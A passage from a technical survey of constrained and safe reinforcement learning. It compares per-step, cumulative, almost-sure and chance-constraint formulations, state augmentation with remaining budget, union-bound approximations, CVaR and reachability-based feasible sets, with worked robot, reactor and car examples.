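| Expected cumulative cost | Expected per-step cost | $\xi_h = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\eta_h]$ |
| Almost-sure per-step cost, fixed threshold | Almost-sure per-step cost, time-varying threshold | $\xi_h = \xi$ at every step |
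| Almost-sure cumulative cost | Almost-sure per-step cost, time-varying threshold | $\xi_h = \eta_h$ |

One theorem combines the two substitutions for averages to show that the expected per-step constraint is at least as general as the limits on expected cumulative cost and expected visits. Another combines the two almost-sure substitutions to show that the almost-sure per-step constraint with a time-varying threshold is at least as general as the almost-sure budget and the fixed per-step threshold. The joint chance constraint cannot be transformed into either of these per-step constraints. The only relation shown is that the expected per-step constraint approximates it conservatively, through the union bound.

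If the theorems hold, researchers could concentrate on algorithms for two problems. Wachi and colleagues find this attractive because they consider per-step constraints easier to handle than cumulative ones, in theory and in practice.

### What a threshold may depend on

Both substitutions that involve $\eta_h$ have the same problem. The definition of a per-step constraint uses thresholds $\xi_h$ that the designer fixes before the agent chooses a policy, but the remaining budget depends on what has already happened in the episode.

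The robot with two trips shows that this breaks the transformation because, as the previous section noted, no pair of thresholds fixed in advance allows one shortcut on either trip but not two. Changing the cost function too, as the substitution for unsafe states does, doesn't help, even if the designer can assign any cost to each road on each trip and any threshold to each trip. The shortcut must pass the check on the first trip to allow "shortcut, then long road", and on the second trip to allow "long road, then shortcut", so a robot that takes both shortcuts passes both checks.

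For expected cost, the proposed threshold $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\eta_h]$ is an average over episodes, so it doesn't depend on any particular history, but it does depend on the policy. With a budget of 1, the expected remaining budget before the second trip is 0 for a robot that starts with the shortcut, 1 for a robot that starts with the long road, and 1/2 for a robot that chooses between them by tossing a coin. The argument about the two single-shortcut plans also applies here, so no single set of thresholds works for all policies.

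Allowing thresholds to depend on the policy would also make transformability trivial. Any constraint, including a joint chance constraint, could be rewritten as a per-step constraint with the same feasible policies by setting the cost to 1 everywhere and the threshold to 1 for policies that satisfy the original constraint and 0 for the others. The agent would learn nothing new from the rewritten constraint, because finding the threshold already requires knowing whether the policy is feasible.

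Both theorems are therefore false if "threshold" means a number fixed in advance. The remaining-budget identity still holds in every episode, so the next step is to find a setting that allows the threshold to depend on the history.

### Adding the budget to the state

One solution is to add the remaining budget to the state. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) does this for the almost-sure budget. ("Sauté" is short for "safety augmented".) It replaces the state $s$ with the pair $(s, z)$, where $z$ starts at the full budget and follows the recursion for $\eta$. The pair is again Markov, since its next value depends only on its present value and the action. The constraint becomes $z \ge 0$ at all times, with probability one.

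After this change a fixed threshold is enough, because the limit on $z$ is zero at every step and in every episode, and the state now includes the part that varies. The time-varying threshold is therefore more general than the fixed one only when the state omits the information that makes the limit vary.

The second part of the construction removes the constraint altogether by changing the reward:

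$$\tilde r(s,z,a) = \begin{cases} r(s,a) & \text{if } z \ge 0,\\ -\infty & \text{if } z < 0.\end{cases}$$

(Sootla and colleagues minimise a task cost, so their version has the opposite sign.) An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then maximise $\tilde r$. Any policy with a positive probability of overspending has an expected return of minus infinity, so a policy with a finite return stays within the budget with probability one. If an optimal policy with a finite return exists, it also solves the constrained problem, because both problems have the same objective among the policies that never overspend.

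A computer can't learn from infinite penalties, so in practice Sootla and colleagues apply a large finite penalty $n$ at each step on which the budget is negative. They prove that an optimal policy for this version need only depend on the present state and remaining budget, and that the optimal value approaches that of the infinite-penalty version as $n$ grows. These results require bounded and sufficiently regular task costs, a closed and bounded set of actions, and transitions that vary continuously with the state and action. They do not guarantee that the optimal policy for a particular $n$ never overspends, and Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that in some settings a large $n$ may not give a good approximation.

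The construction is simple to use because it changes the environment and not the learning algorithm. It also makes the budget an initial condition, so training with randomly chosen initial budgets can produce one policy for a range of budgets. However, each additional constraint adds a dimension to the state, and the construction does not prevent violations during training.

### Why the agent needs to see the budget

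Adding the budget to the state does not strictly meet the definition of transformability, because it changes the decision problem. It also enlarges the set of policies, which may let the agent earn more reward.

Suppose the shortcut is muddy half the time, independently on each trip. It costs 1 when muddy and 0 when dry, and the robot finds out only by taking it. The budget is still 1, and the total cost must stay within it almost surely. If the robot can't take past costs into account, it can risk the shortcut on only one of its trips, because any chance of taking it twice brings a chance of mud both times. It then earns at most 1. A robot that knows its remaining budget takes the shortcut on the first trip and takes it again only if it was dry. This robot never exceeds the budget and earns 1.5 on average.

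Several papers make the general point that a policy for an almost-sure budget may need to track the budget as well as the state. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, argue that policies based on the state alone are insufficient for constraints that must hold with probability one, and that adding a single number, the budget, gives a rich class of policies. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL* (2020) gives an example where the agent reaches a junction with one branch worth 0.5 and another worth 1, and the right choice depends on how much of its budget of 0.5 is left. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies agents that must stay within budget at every moment, which is the same as an almost-sure budget when costs are nonnegative. It proves that policies that ignore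 accumulated cost can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy, even with one state, two actions and two steps. Under an expected budget, however, some memoryless randomised policy is always optimal.

The budget must also be large enough to cover future costs. If every route out of a state costs at least 0.5, an agent that arrives with 0.3 left has not yet overspent but inevitably will. Castellano and colleagues therefore compute the smallest budget with which an agent can act safely from each state. This minimum satisfies an equation much like the one for an ordinary value function. Before the agent starts to look for reward, it can use the minimum to rule out combinations of state and budget from which it cannot act safely.

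Even with the budget added to the state, the problem is NP-hard, according to *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, because it includes the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of items under a weight limit. At each step the agent can take an item, with the item's value as the reward and its weight as the cost, and the remaining budget is the room left. Different selections from $n$ items can have up to $2^n$ different total weights, so the enlarged state space can be enormous even if the original one is tiny.

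The same paper shows that the maximum reward can jump when the budget changes slightly. In the original two-trip example, reducing the almost-sure budget from 1 to 0.99 rules out every shortcut and cuts the maximum reward from 1 to 0. Under an expected budget, the same reduction lowers the maximum reward by only 0.01, because the robot can take one shortcut with probability 0.99. This sensitivity is worrying if the agent has to estimate its costs from data.

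### Revealing the threshold one step at a time

Another way to let the threshold depend on the history is to build that dependence into the formulation, as *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) does in its generalised safe exploration problem. The problem uses the almost-sure per-step constraint with a time-varying threshold $b_h$, but assumes that the agent learns $b_h$ only at step $h$, as a driver learns each speed limit on reaching the sign. The threshold may then depend on the episode so far, and setting $b_h = \eta_h$ gives exactly the almost-sure budget. Unlike a threshold that depends on the policy, this one is not trivial, because the agent can compute it from costs it has already observed.

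The resulting constraint has the same feasible policies as the almost-sure budget, whether or not a policy can depend on $b_h$. But in the muddy shortcut example, the robot earns 1.5 only if its policy can depend on $b_h$. The 2023 paper formally defines a policy as a map from states alone to actions, although its algorithm uses $b_h$ to choose actions. Including $b_h$ in the state resolves this mismatch and, for a cumulative budget, gives the same construction as Sauté RL.

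The generalised problem is also stricter than the survey's version because the constraint must hold throughout training, which can be impossible. If the threshold is 0.1 and every available action has a cost of 0.5, the agent has no safe choice, and it may not predict this when it knows little about the environment. Wachi and colleagues therefore assume that the optimal policy keeps a margin below every threshold and that the agent can trigger an emergency stop, which their algorithm MASE relies on.

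### Expected visits as an almost-sure constraint

Besides the equivalence with the almost-sure budget, the 2023 paper's central theorem on formulations covers the limit on expected visits to unsafe states. The 2024 survey, by the same first author, classifies that limit as a constraint on an average. Under the survey's definition, the two classifications can't both be right, because a limit on an average permits individual violations that an almost-sure limit would not.

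The proof is in an appendix. It begins correctly, by splitting the limit on the expected total into a limit for each step, as the remaining-budget argument does. It then defines the cost and the threshold at step $h$ as

$$g_h = \mathbb{P}_\pi(s_h \in S_{\text{unsafe}}), \qquad b_h = \gamma^{-h}\left(\xi - \sum_{h'=1}^{h-1}\gamma^{h'}\,\mathbb{P}_\pi(s_{h'} \in S_{\text{unsafe}})\right),$$

and writes the constraint as $\mathbb{P}_\pi[g_h \le b_h] = 1$. Neither quantity varies between episodes, because both are already averages over them. The statement inside the brackets is simply true or false for a given policy, so "with probability one" adds nothing.

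A robot at a disaster site might have a 10 percent chance of slipping under a damaged roof at one step and be safe at all others. The limit on the expected number of visits under the roof is 0.2, without discounting. The appendix sets the cost at that step to 0.1 and the threshold to 0.2, so the constraint holds "almost surely" even though the robot ends up under the roof in one episode out of ten.

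This step requires a cost that can depend on the policy and the time, which the general problem does not allow because it defines the cost as a function of state and action. The Markov property, which Wachi and colleagues cite here, concerns how the next state depends on the present one. It doesn't turn an average over possible states into a function of the actual state. If we condition on the actual state, the probability becomes 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere, so the robot breaks its limit whenever it slips. The threshold must also depend on the policy, so the agent can't compute it from the episode in progress, as the problem assumes it can. The agent needs to know the transition probabilities or estimate them from many episodes.

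The conversion is valid if nothing is random. The paper already assumes a single starting state and a deterministic policy. If the transitions are also deterministic, every episode under a given policy is the same, so the average number of visits equals the actual number and the remaining budget is known at each step. In a random environment, only a conservative approximation is available, which is to require that the agent almost surely never enter an unsafe state. An agent that meets this requirement satisfies any limit on expected visits.

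The main text of the 2023 paper gives another reason to doubt the claim, because it places limits on expected cumulative cost outside the scope of the generalised problem. Expected visits are a special case of expected cost, and the appendix's argument would work for any other nonnegative cost too. If the argument were valid, the generalised problem would include the whole family of limits that the main text excludes, so the survey's classification is better.

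### Tracking a budget for an average

Limits on averages can still use the remaining budget $\eta_h$ if the state includes it. The designer can define a new cost $c(s_h,a_h) - \eta_h$ and require its average to be at most zero at each step. The cost function and threshold are then the same for all policies, and the constraint is exactly equivalent to the expected budget. (If costs must lie between 0 and 1, the designer can shift and rescale them when episodes have finite length.) With this change, the survey's theorem holds for expectations, but the constraint doesn't help an agent in the middle of an episode, because the agent can't determine from one episode whether an average over all episodes is within its limit.

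In *Beyond Hard Constraints*, Brahmanage and Kumar (2026) look for a rule to apply at each step, and let the agent take an action $a$ in state $s$ only if the lowest achievable expected cost after doing so, $Q^*(s,a)$, is within its current budget. Subtracting actual costs from the budget works when everything is deterministic but not when transitions are random. Suppose, ignoring discounting, that an agent with a budget of 1 takes a zero-cost action that leads with equal probability to a good state, where it can avoid all further cost, or a bad state, where the lowest expected cost is 1.6. The rule allows this action because its expected cost is 0.8. But if the agent lands in the bad state, its budget is still 1, so the rule allows no action there.

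Their solution is to give the agent a new budget that depends on where it lands:

$$\eta' = V^*(s') + \frac{\eta - Q^*(s,a)}{\gamma}$$

Here $V^*(s')$ is the lowest expected future cost from the new state $s'$. Each new state's budget is this minimum plus the slack that the action left over. In the example the slack is 0.2, so the good state gets 0.2 and the bad state 1.8. These average to 1, the amount ordinary subtraction would leave, because the smaller budget in the good state offsets the larger one in the bad state. Brahmanage and Kumar prove that if the original budget is achievable, an agent that follows this rule always has an acceptable action and meets the budget in expectation.

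The rule is a conservative approximation of the expected budget because it excludes some feasible policies. For example, a policy that incurs a cost of 0.4 in the good state and 1.6 in the bad one has an expected cost of exactly 1, but the rule forbids it because the good state's budget is only 0.2. In a small grid world where the optimal policy is computable, they found that the rule reduced reward only a little, and by less as the movements became more predictable.

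### When a per-step limit makes the budget redundant

A fixed limit on each step can also guarantee a limit on the total, without any tracking. If the cost never exceeds $\bar D$, then

$$\sum_{h=0}^{\infty}\gamma^h c_h \le \sum_{h=0}^{\infty}\gamma^h \bar D = \frac{\bar D}{1-\gamma},$$

and requiring the right-hand side to be within the budget $\xi$ gives the condition already mentioned from *MDPO*, a paper on training robot hands under both kinds of limit: $\bar D \le (1-\gamma)\,\xi$. For expected costs the argument needs only the average cost at each step to be at most $\bar D$.

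The condition assumes that the maximum cost could recur forever, so it is stricter than necessary for short episodes. In the earlier example, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and a budget of 25, the discount weights add up to 63.4 instead of 100 if episodes last 100 steps, so a limit of 0.39 instead of 0.25 is enough. Without discounting, the limit is the budget divided by the number of steps. For the robot with two trips and a budget of 1, that is 1/2 per trip. As an almost-sure limit, this rules out every shortcut and reduces the maximum reward from 1 to 0.

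*MDPO* also uses state augmentation in the opposite direction, to express a per-step limit as a limit on a sum. It adds the highest cost so far in the episode to the state, and replaces each new cost with the amount by which it exceeds that maximum, or zero if it doesn't. The replacement costs add up to the highest cost of the episode, so an algorithm built for cumulative costs can limit its average. This is stricter than the paper's original limit on the average cost at each step, although the paper treats it as a restatement. A robot that tosses a coin before each trip has an average cost of 1/2 on both trips, but its highest cost in an episode averages 3/4.

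The inclusion doesn't apply in the paper's experiments. With a discount factor of 0.998 and a budget of 35, it would require a per-step limit of 0.07 or less, but the limit is 1. That limit guarantees only that the discounted total stays below 500, so the agent has to satisfy the two constraints separately.

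## Limits on expected cost and limits on the probability of harm

The joint chance constraint limits the probability that an episode contains any violation, but most algorithms for constrained MDPs can only limit an average. The usual solution is to limit an average that is never smaller than this probability. This is safe but can be very strict, so some researchers constrain the probability itself, or a measure that also reflects how bad the worst episodes are.

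### The union bound

Let $N$ be the number of steps an episode spends in unsafe states. $N$ is at least 1 if the episode contains a violation and 0 otherwise, so averaging over episodes gives

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi(N \ge 1) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[N] = \sum_{h=0}^{H}\mathbb{P}_\pi(s_h \in S_{\text{unsafe}}).$$

If the expected number of unsafe steps is at most $\delta$, the probability of any unsafe step is also at most $\delta$. This follows from the union bound, also called Boole's inequality, which doesn't require the steps to be independent.

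Wachi and colleagues prove their conservative approximation using this argument, which they take from 2015 work by Ono and colleagues on robotic space exploration. Unlike their rewriting of cumulative budgets, the approximation doesn't need thresholds that depend on the policy. The designer can divide $\delta$ among the steps in advance, and any policy that keeps the risk at each step within that step's share satisfies the chance constraint.

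Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, turn the bound into a cumulative constraint. For an episode with steps 0 to $H$, they require the expected share of safe steps to satisfy

$$\frac{1}{H+1}\sum_{h=0}^{H}\mathbb{P}_\pi(s_h \in S_{\text{safe}}) \;\ge\; 1-\frac{\delta}{H+1}.$$

Multiplying by $H+1$ shows that this is the same as $\mathbb{E}_\pi[N] \le \delta$. The left side is an average of 0-or-1 rewards, so standard algorithms can handle it.

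Dividing $\delta$ by the number of steps is essential. Suppose an episode has 1,000 steps and the designer wants at most 1 percent of episodes to contain a violation. If the designer only required 99 percent of steps to be safe, the agent could spend ten steps in unsafe states in every episode. The correct requirement is that 99.999 percent of steps be safe on average, which is a risk of one in 100,000 per step. Paternain and colleagues prove that a policy meeting this requirement exists if some policy has a probability of any violation of at most $\delta/(H+1)$, which here is also one in 100,000.

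### The effect of discounting

Many algorithms discount costs, which weakens the guarantee because late violations count for less. For tasks that never end, Paternain and colleagues guarantee safety only up to a chosen step $T$. Every violation up to that step has a weight of at least $\gamma^T$, so limiting the expected discounted number of unsafe steps to $\gamma^T\delta$ keeps the probability of any violation by step $T$ to at most $\delta$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the limit for the first 1,000 steps is about 0.0000004.

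*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* extends the design to discounted episodes of fixed length. Each step has a cost of $1 - \delta/(H+1)$ in an unsafe state and $-\delta/(H+1)$ in a safe one, and the expected discounted total must not exceed zero. It follows that

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{h=0}^{H}\gamma^h\,\mathbb{I}(s_h \in S_{\text{unsafe}})\right] \le \frac{\delta}{H+1}\sum_{h=0}^{H}\gamma^h,$$

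where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The smallest weight on the left is $\gamma^H$, so dividing by it gives an upper limit on the undiscounted count, and the union bound then gives

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi(N \ge 1) \le \delta\,\kappa(\gamma), \qquad \kappa(\gamma) = \frac{1}{H+1}\sum_{k=0}^{H}\gamma^{-k}.$$

The probability of a violation can therefore exceed $\delta$ by at most $\varepsilon(\gamma) = \delta(\kappa(\gamma)-1)$, which is no more than $\delta H(1-\gamma)/(2\gamma^H)$. Without discounting, this error is zero. To restore the exact guarantee, the designer can divide the allowance $\delta/(H+1)$ by $\kappa(\gamma)$. The table shows the effect for 1,000 steps and a limit of 1 percent.

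| Discount factor | Guaranteed limit on the probability of a violation | Allowance per step that restores 1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.00001 |
| 0.9999 | 1.05% | 0.0000095 |
| 0.999 | 1.72% | 0.0000058 |
| 0.99 | none (the formula gives more than 100%) | 0.000000004 |

The error term assumes the worst case, in which all violations happen at the last step. If the risk is the same at every step, both sides of the inequality shrink by the same factor and the 1 percent limit still holds. But an agent that maximises reward has an incentive to postpone its violations until they count for less towards the limit, so the worst case still matters.

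The paper uses discounting anyway because this worked better in practice. It also smooths the cost so that a safe state near the boundary has a slightly higher cost than one far from it. The smoothed cost is never lower than the original, so the guarantee still holds. However, the costs of two safe states differ by at most $\delta/(H+1)$, or 0.00001 in the 1,000-step case, while those of a safe and an unsafe state differ by almost 1.

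### What the approximation gives up

The converse of the union bound fails because a single violation can last many steps. The gap is easy to calculate:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[N] = \mathbb{P}_\pi(N \ge 1)\;\times\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[N \mid N \ge 1].$$

The expected number of unsafe steps equals the probability of a violation multiplied by the average number of unsafe steps in episodes that have any. If 1 percent of episodes enter an unsafe region and stay there for 100 steps, the probability of a violation is 0.01 but the expected count is 1. Limiting the probability to $\delta$ guarantees only that the expected count is at most $(H+1)\delta$, which is about 10 in the 1,000-step case with $\delta = 0.01$.

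An agent with these 100-step visits meets a chance constraint of 1 percent. To bring its expected count down to 0.01, it would have to enter the region in only one episode in 10,000. To show with 95 percent confidence that the violation rate is below 1 percent, a tester needs about 300 episodes without a violation. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000. If no policy is that safe, the approximate problem has no solution even though the original does.

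How much reward this costs depends on the task. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, compare the best reward under the chance constraint, $R_{\text{prob}}$, with the best reward under the limit on the count, $R_{\text{count}}$. If the agent can represent every possible policy, then

$$R_{\text{count}} \;\le\; R_{\text{prob}} \;\le\; R_{\text{count}} + \lambda\,\delta\,\frac{H}{H+1}.$$

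Here $\lambda$ is the optimal Lagrange multiplier of the count problem, which is roughly how fast the best reward rises as the required share of safe steps falls. The proof relaxes the required share from $1-\delta/(H+1)$ to $1-\delta$. Every policy that meets the chance constraint also meets the relaxed requirement, and the relaxation raises the best reward by at most $\lambda\delta H/(H+1)$.

The two problems are the same when $\delta = 0$. For positive $\delta$, the bound can be loose because $\lambda$ applies to a share of steps and so tends to grow with episode length. Suppose that allowing one more unsafe step per episode, on average, would raise the reward by 2 units. With 1,000 steps per episode, $\lambda$ is then 2,000, so at a limit of 1 percent the possible loss is about 20 units.

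The approximation is exact if an episode ends at its first violation, as when a drone crashes, because $N$ is then never more than 1. In other tasks, the designer can get the same result by adding a flag to the state that records whether a violation has already happened, and assigning a cost of 1 only to the first. Without discounting, the expected total cost then equals the probability of a violation, so the chance constraint becomes an ordinary expected cumulative constraint. As with the remaining budget, adding the flag changes the decision problem and is not a transformation in the strict sense used earlier.

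Whether the flag is an improvement depends on the kind of harm. Once it is set, further violations don't count, so the constraint gives an agent that sees the flag no reason to leave the unsafe region. The original chance constraint also treats episodes with one unsafe step and with 100 as equally bad. If a robot does more damage the longer it stays in the region, a limit on the expected number of violations may be closer to what the designer wants.

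### Constraining the probability directly

Deep reinforcement learning algorithms usually improve a policy by following a gradient, which shows how a small change in the policy's parameters $\theta$ would affect the quantity of interest. To obtain one for the probability of safety, let $G$ be 1 if every step of an episode is safe and 0 otherwise, so that this probability is the average of $G$. The probability of an episode is a product of transition probabilities, which don't depend on $\theta$, and action probabilities, which do. Differentiating its logarithm leaves only the second kind, and

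$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{P}_{\pi_\theta}(\text{all steps safe}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[G\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_h \mid s_h)\right].$$

The last action is left out because it can't affect any state in the episode. The agent can estimate the gradient from recorded episodes without knowing the transition probabilities. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2022) believed that their explicit formula for probabilistic constraints, in *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, was the first. But *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* derives a more general version from the likelihood-ratio method, which Glynn described in 1990. This version works for any bounded score of a whole episode, including total cost. Such a score can capture harms that a list of unsafe states can't describe. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement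 Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) gives the example of a vehicle's average speed exceeding a limit.

$G$ is hard to learn from because it provides only one bit per episode. If a single step is unsafe, $G$ is zero and the episode contributes nothing to the estimated gradient. An untrained agent that breaks the constraint in almost every episode therefore learns almost nothing about how to satisfy it. When an episode is safe, all its actions get equal credit, whether or not they contributed to safety.

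A nearly safe agent has a similar problem, because it learns which actions are dangerous only by comparing safe episodes with unsafe ones. At a violation rate of 1 percent, a batch of 100 episodes has a 37 percent chance of containing no violations.

Chen and colleagues reduce the problem by replacing $G$ with a weight for each action. The weight is zero if a violation has already happened. Otherwise, it is the probability of staying safe for the rest of the episode, given the current state and action. Every action before the first violation then contributes to the estimate. Apart from a term that averages to zero, the resulting gradient is the one that a standard actor-critic method, which trains a second model to predict future costs, would use for the flagged cost described above.

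The agent still has to learn the probability of staying safe. In a navigation task with five obstacles, Chen and colleagues estimate it with a two-parameter function of the distance to the nearest obstacle, so their method uses knowledge of where the obstacles are. They prove that the new weights have lower variance, but the proof leaves out the policy's gradient, which multiplies those weights. They acknowledge that their claim about the full estimate is only an intuition.

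The direct approach did better in their experiments. In a simulated lunar landing, the target was for the craft to stay below a speed limit from start to finish in 95 percent of landings. The averages over ten training runs were as follows.

| Method | Landings that stayed below the speed limit |
|---|---|
| No constraint | 84.3% |
| Limit on the average | 89.0% |
| Direct constraint, one weight per episode | 93.3% |
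| Direct constraint, separate weights per action | 95.3% |

The last method also earned almost as much reward as the unconstrained one. However, a policy that satisfies the strict limit on the average must be at least 95 percent safe. The 89 percent result means that either training failed to meet this limit or the experiment used a looser one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the formulation.

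In CarGoal1, a driving task from the Safety Gym benchmark, the method with direct constraints achieved a return of 14.6 and 99 percent safety, while the cumulative method achieved 7.9 and 89 percent. In the similar PointGoal1 task, the returns were 6.8 and 5.6, with standard deviations of about 6, so that difference could easily be noise.

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* covers chance constraints directly in its theory, but reports that the 0-or-1 score "tends to stall learning" in its robot experiments, possibly because the score is so sparse. The paper therefore reverts to a limit on expected cumulative cost, using the smoothed cost described earlier.

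An alternative is to adjust the safety margin until the agent is safe often enough. *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization* (2020) trains the agent on stricter limits than the real ones and searches for the smallest margin that gives the required probability of satisfying all the real constraints. Because the search uses the agent's own violation rate, it avoids the looseness of the union bound. The agent can also still learn from the size of each violation, instead of only from whether each episode had one.

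### Conditional value at risk

A chance constraint on total cost ignores how far an episode exceeds the budget. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) takes this into account by averaging the cost over the worst episodes. Its definition starts from value at risk, which is the quantile of the cost $C$ at a chosen level $\alpha$:

$$\text{VaR}_\alpha(C) = \min\{x : \mathbb{P}(C \le x) \ge \alpha\}, \qquad \text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_{x}\left\{x + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\max(C-x,\,0)]}{1-\alpha}\right\}.$$

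The second formula gives the average cost of the worst $1-\alpha$ share of episodes. At $\alpha = 0$ this is the ordinary average, and as $\alpha$ approaches 1 it approaches the worst case.

In the chemical reactor example, the cost is the number of minutes a batch spends above the maximum temperature. Two controllers, C and D, each cause no overheating in 90 percent of batches and 5 minutes of it in 8 percent. In the remaining 2 percent, C overheats the reactor for 50 minutes and D for 15.

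| Measure | Controller C | Controller D |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 1.4 minutes | 0.7 minutes |
| Probability of more than 10 minutes | 2% | 2% |
| Value at risk, 95% level | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Conditional value at risk, 95% level | 23 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Worst case | 50 minutes | 15 minutes |

For controller C, the worst 5 percent of batches are the 2 percent with a cost of 50 minutes and another 3 percent with a cost of 5 minutes, so their average cost is $(0.02 \times 50 + 0.03 \times 5)/0.05 = 23$ minutes. With a limit of 10 minutes, both controllers satisfy a constraint on the average cost over all batches and a chance constraint that allows violations in 5 percent of batches. Only D satisfies the limit on CVaR, and both controllers exceed 10 minutes in some batches.

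CVaR is never smaller than the average cost or the value at risk at the same level. Limiting CVaR to $d$ therefore also limits the average cost to $d$ and the probability that the cost exceeds $d$ to $1-\alpha$, so a CVaR constraint is a conservative approximation of both constraints. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* lists Chow and colleagues (2017) among those who have studied percentile risk constraints in reinforcement learning.

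Value at risk is hard to use in planning because the values for individual steps don't add up to the value for the whole episode, as *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (Xia and Pan, 2025) points out. If each of two steps independently has a 4 percent chance of costing 1, the value at risk of each is zero at the 95 percent level. But the chance that at least one of them incurs the cost is 7.8 percent, so the value at risk of the total is 1. Ordinary dynamic programming, which builds the value of an episode from the values of its parts, therefore fails. Xia and Pan instead solve a series of problems that each minimise a probability.

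For CVaR, the formula above gives another way to avoid the problem. Once $x$ is fixed, the agent can track how much of $x$ it has used, just as it tracks a remaining budget, and it incurs a penalty for any excess.

### Planning and randomising under a chance constraint

Planning under chance constraints is hard even when the model is known, because the best action in one state depends on the probability of failure in the rest of the policy, so the agent can't choose its actions separately (Ayton and Williams, 2018). *Vulcan* derives a constraint that applies to each state history individually and guarantees that the policy meets the overall limit. Its algorithm ran tens to hundreds of times faster than linear programming and found policies whose reward was typically within a few percent of the best. It took three minutes on a problem with over $10^{13}$ states.

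Under a limit on the probability of harm, the set of feasible policies can also be nonconvex, meaning that averaging two feasible policies can give an infeasible one. In the earlier example, a robot makes two trips with a budget of one shortcut. If it may exceed the budget in 10 percent of episodes, it can always take the shortcut on the first trip and take it on the second with probability 0.1, or do the reverse. Averaging these two policies trip by trip gives a probability of 0.55 on each trip, and the robot then exceeds the budget in 30 percent of episodes. Under a limit on expected cost, the same averaging would always give another feasible policy.

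*Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* shows that these difficulties don't necessarily mean the agent needs more data. Let $q(s,b,h)$ be the probability of overspending from state $s$ at step $h$ with remaining budget $b$. Under a given policy it satisfies

$$q(s,b,h) = \sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\,q(s',b',h+1),$$

where $a$ is the policy's action and $b'$ is the budget after paying for it. At the end, $q$ is 1 if the budget is negative and 0 otherwise. The algorithm rounds budgets down and costs up, and makes pessimistic assumptions about transition probabilities it has only estimated. The same data can then certify any policy, including one it chooses after seeing the data.

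For a reward within $\varepsilon$ of the comparison policy, which must satisfy the constraint with a margin $\rho$, the required number of sampled transitions is, up to logarithmic factors,

$$\frac{|S|\,|A|}{1-\gamma}\left[\left(\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\,\varepsilon}\right)^{2}+\left(\frac{1}{\rho}\right)^{2}\right].$$

The first term is the usual one for an unconstrained problem, and the second comes from having to check the constraint. The paper proves that no algorithm of this kind can do substantially better. But it assumes that each action can lead to only a few next states, and that a planner can solve the remaining optimisation problem, which may take exponential time.

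This guarantee covers only deterministic policies, and under a chance constraint a randomised policy can earn more than any deterministic one. Suppose an agent makes a single choice between a safe action with no reward and a risky one with a reward of 10 and a 4 percent chance of harm. If the limit on harm is 1 percent, a deterministic agent has to choose the safe action. An agent that takes the risky action with probability 0.25 has a 1 percent chance of harm, which meets the limit, and earns 2.5 on average.

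The best mixture never needs more than two actions in this example. If we plot each action's reward against its risk, mixtures fill the area between the points, and the best mixture at a given risk lies on the upper edge, which consists of lines between pairs of actions. A third action with a reward of 4 and a risk of 2 percent wouldn't help, because mixing it equally with the safe action earns only 2.

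Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Flipping-based Policy for Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, build a policy on this pattern. In each state, the agent tosses a coin to choose between two candidate actions. The candidates and the coin's bias, if any, depend on the state. They limit the risk over a future horizon, which may explain why a coin is useful in many states, whereas a single limit on expected cost requires randomising in at most one state.

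## Safety judged state by state

A car travels at 20 metres per second towards a wall 15 metres away. Its brakes can slow it by at most 10 metres per second every second, so it needs 20 metres to stop. Even if it brakes fully at once, it hits the wall one second later at 10 metres per second. The car still satisfies a constraint that forbids contact with the wall, but no policy can prevent the violation.

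When we limit the cost at each step, we therefore also need to identify the states from which the agent can still obey the limit. We first do this assuming that transitions are deterministic and that the constraint must hold forever.

### Feasible states

Write the constraint as $g(s) \le 0$. For a car at distance $d$ from the wall, $g = -d$. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, call a state safe if it satisfies this inequality now. The feasible set of a policy is smaller, because it contains only the states from which the policy never breaks the constraint:

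$$S^{\pi} = \{s : g(s_h) \le 0 \text{ for every } h \ge 0, \text{ starting from } s \text{ and following } \pi\}.$$

The largest feasible set $S^*$ is the union of the feasible sets of all policies, and its members are the feasible states. At speed $v$ the car's shortest stopping distance is $v^2/20$, so a state is feasible if $d \ge v^2/20$. The car therefore needs at least 5 metres at a speed of 10, 20 metres at 20 and 45 metres at 30.

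An algorithm can't check infinitely many steps one by one, but checking only the next few can miss a later crash. Suppose a controller requires only that the car can avoid the wall for the next second. At 20 metres per second, the car travels 15 metres in that time under full braking, so a car 16 metres away passes the check and then crashes.

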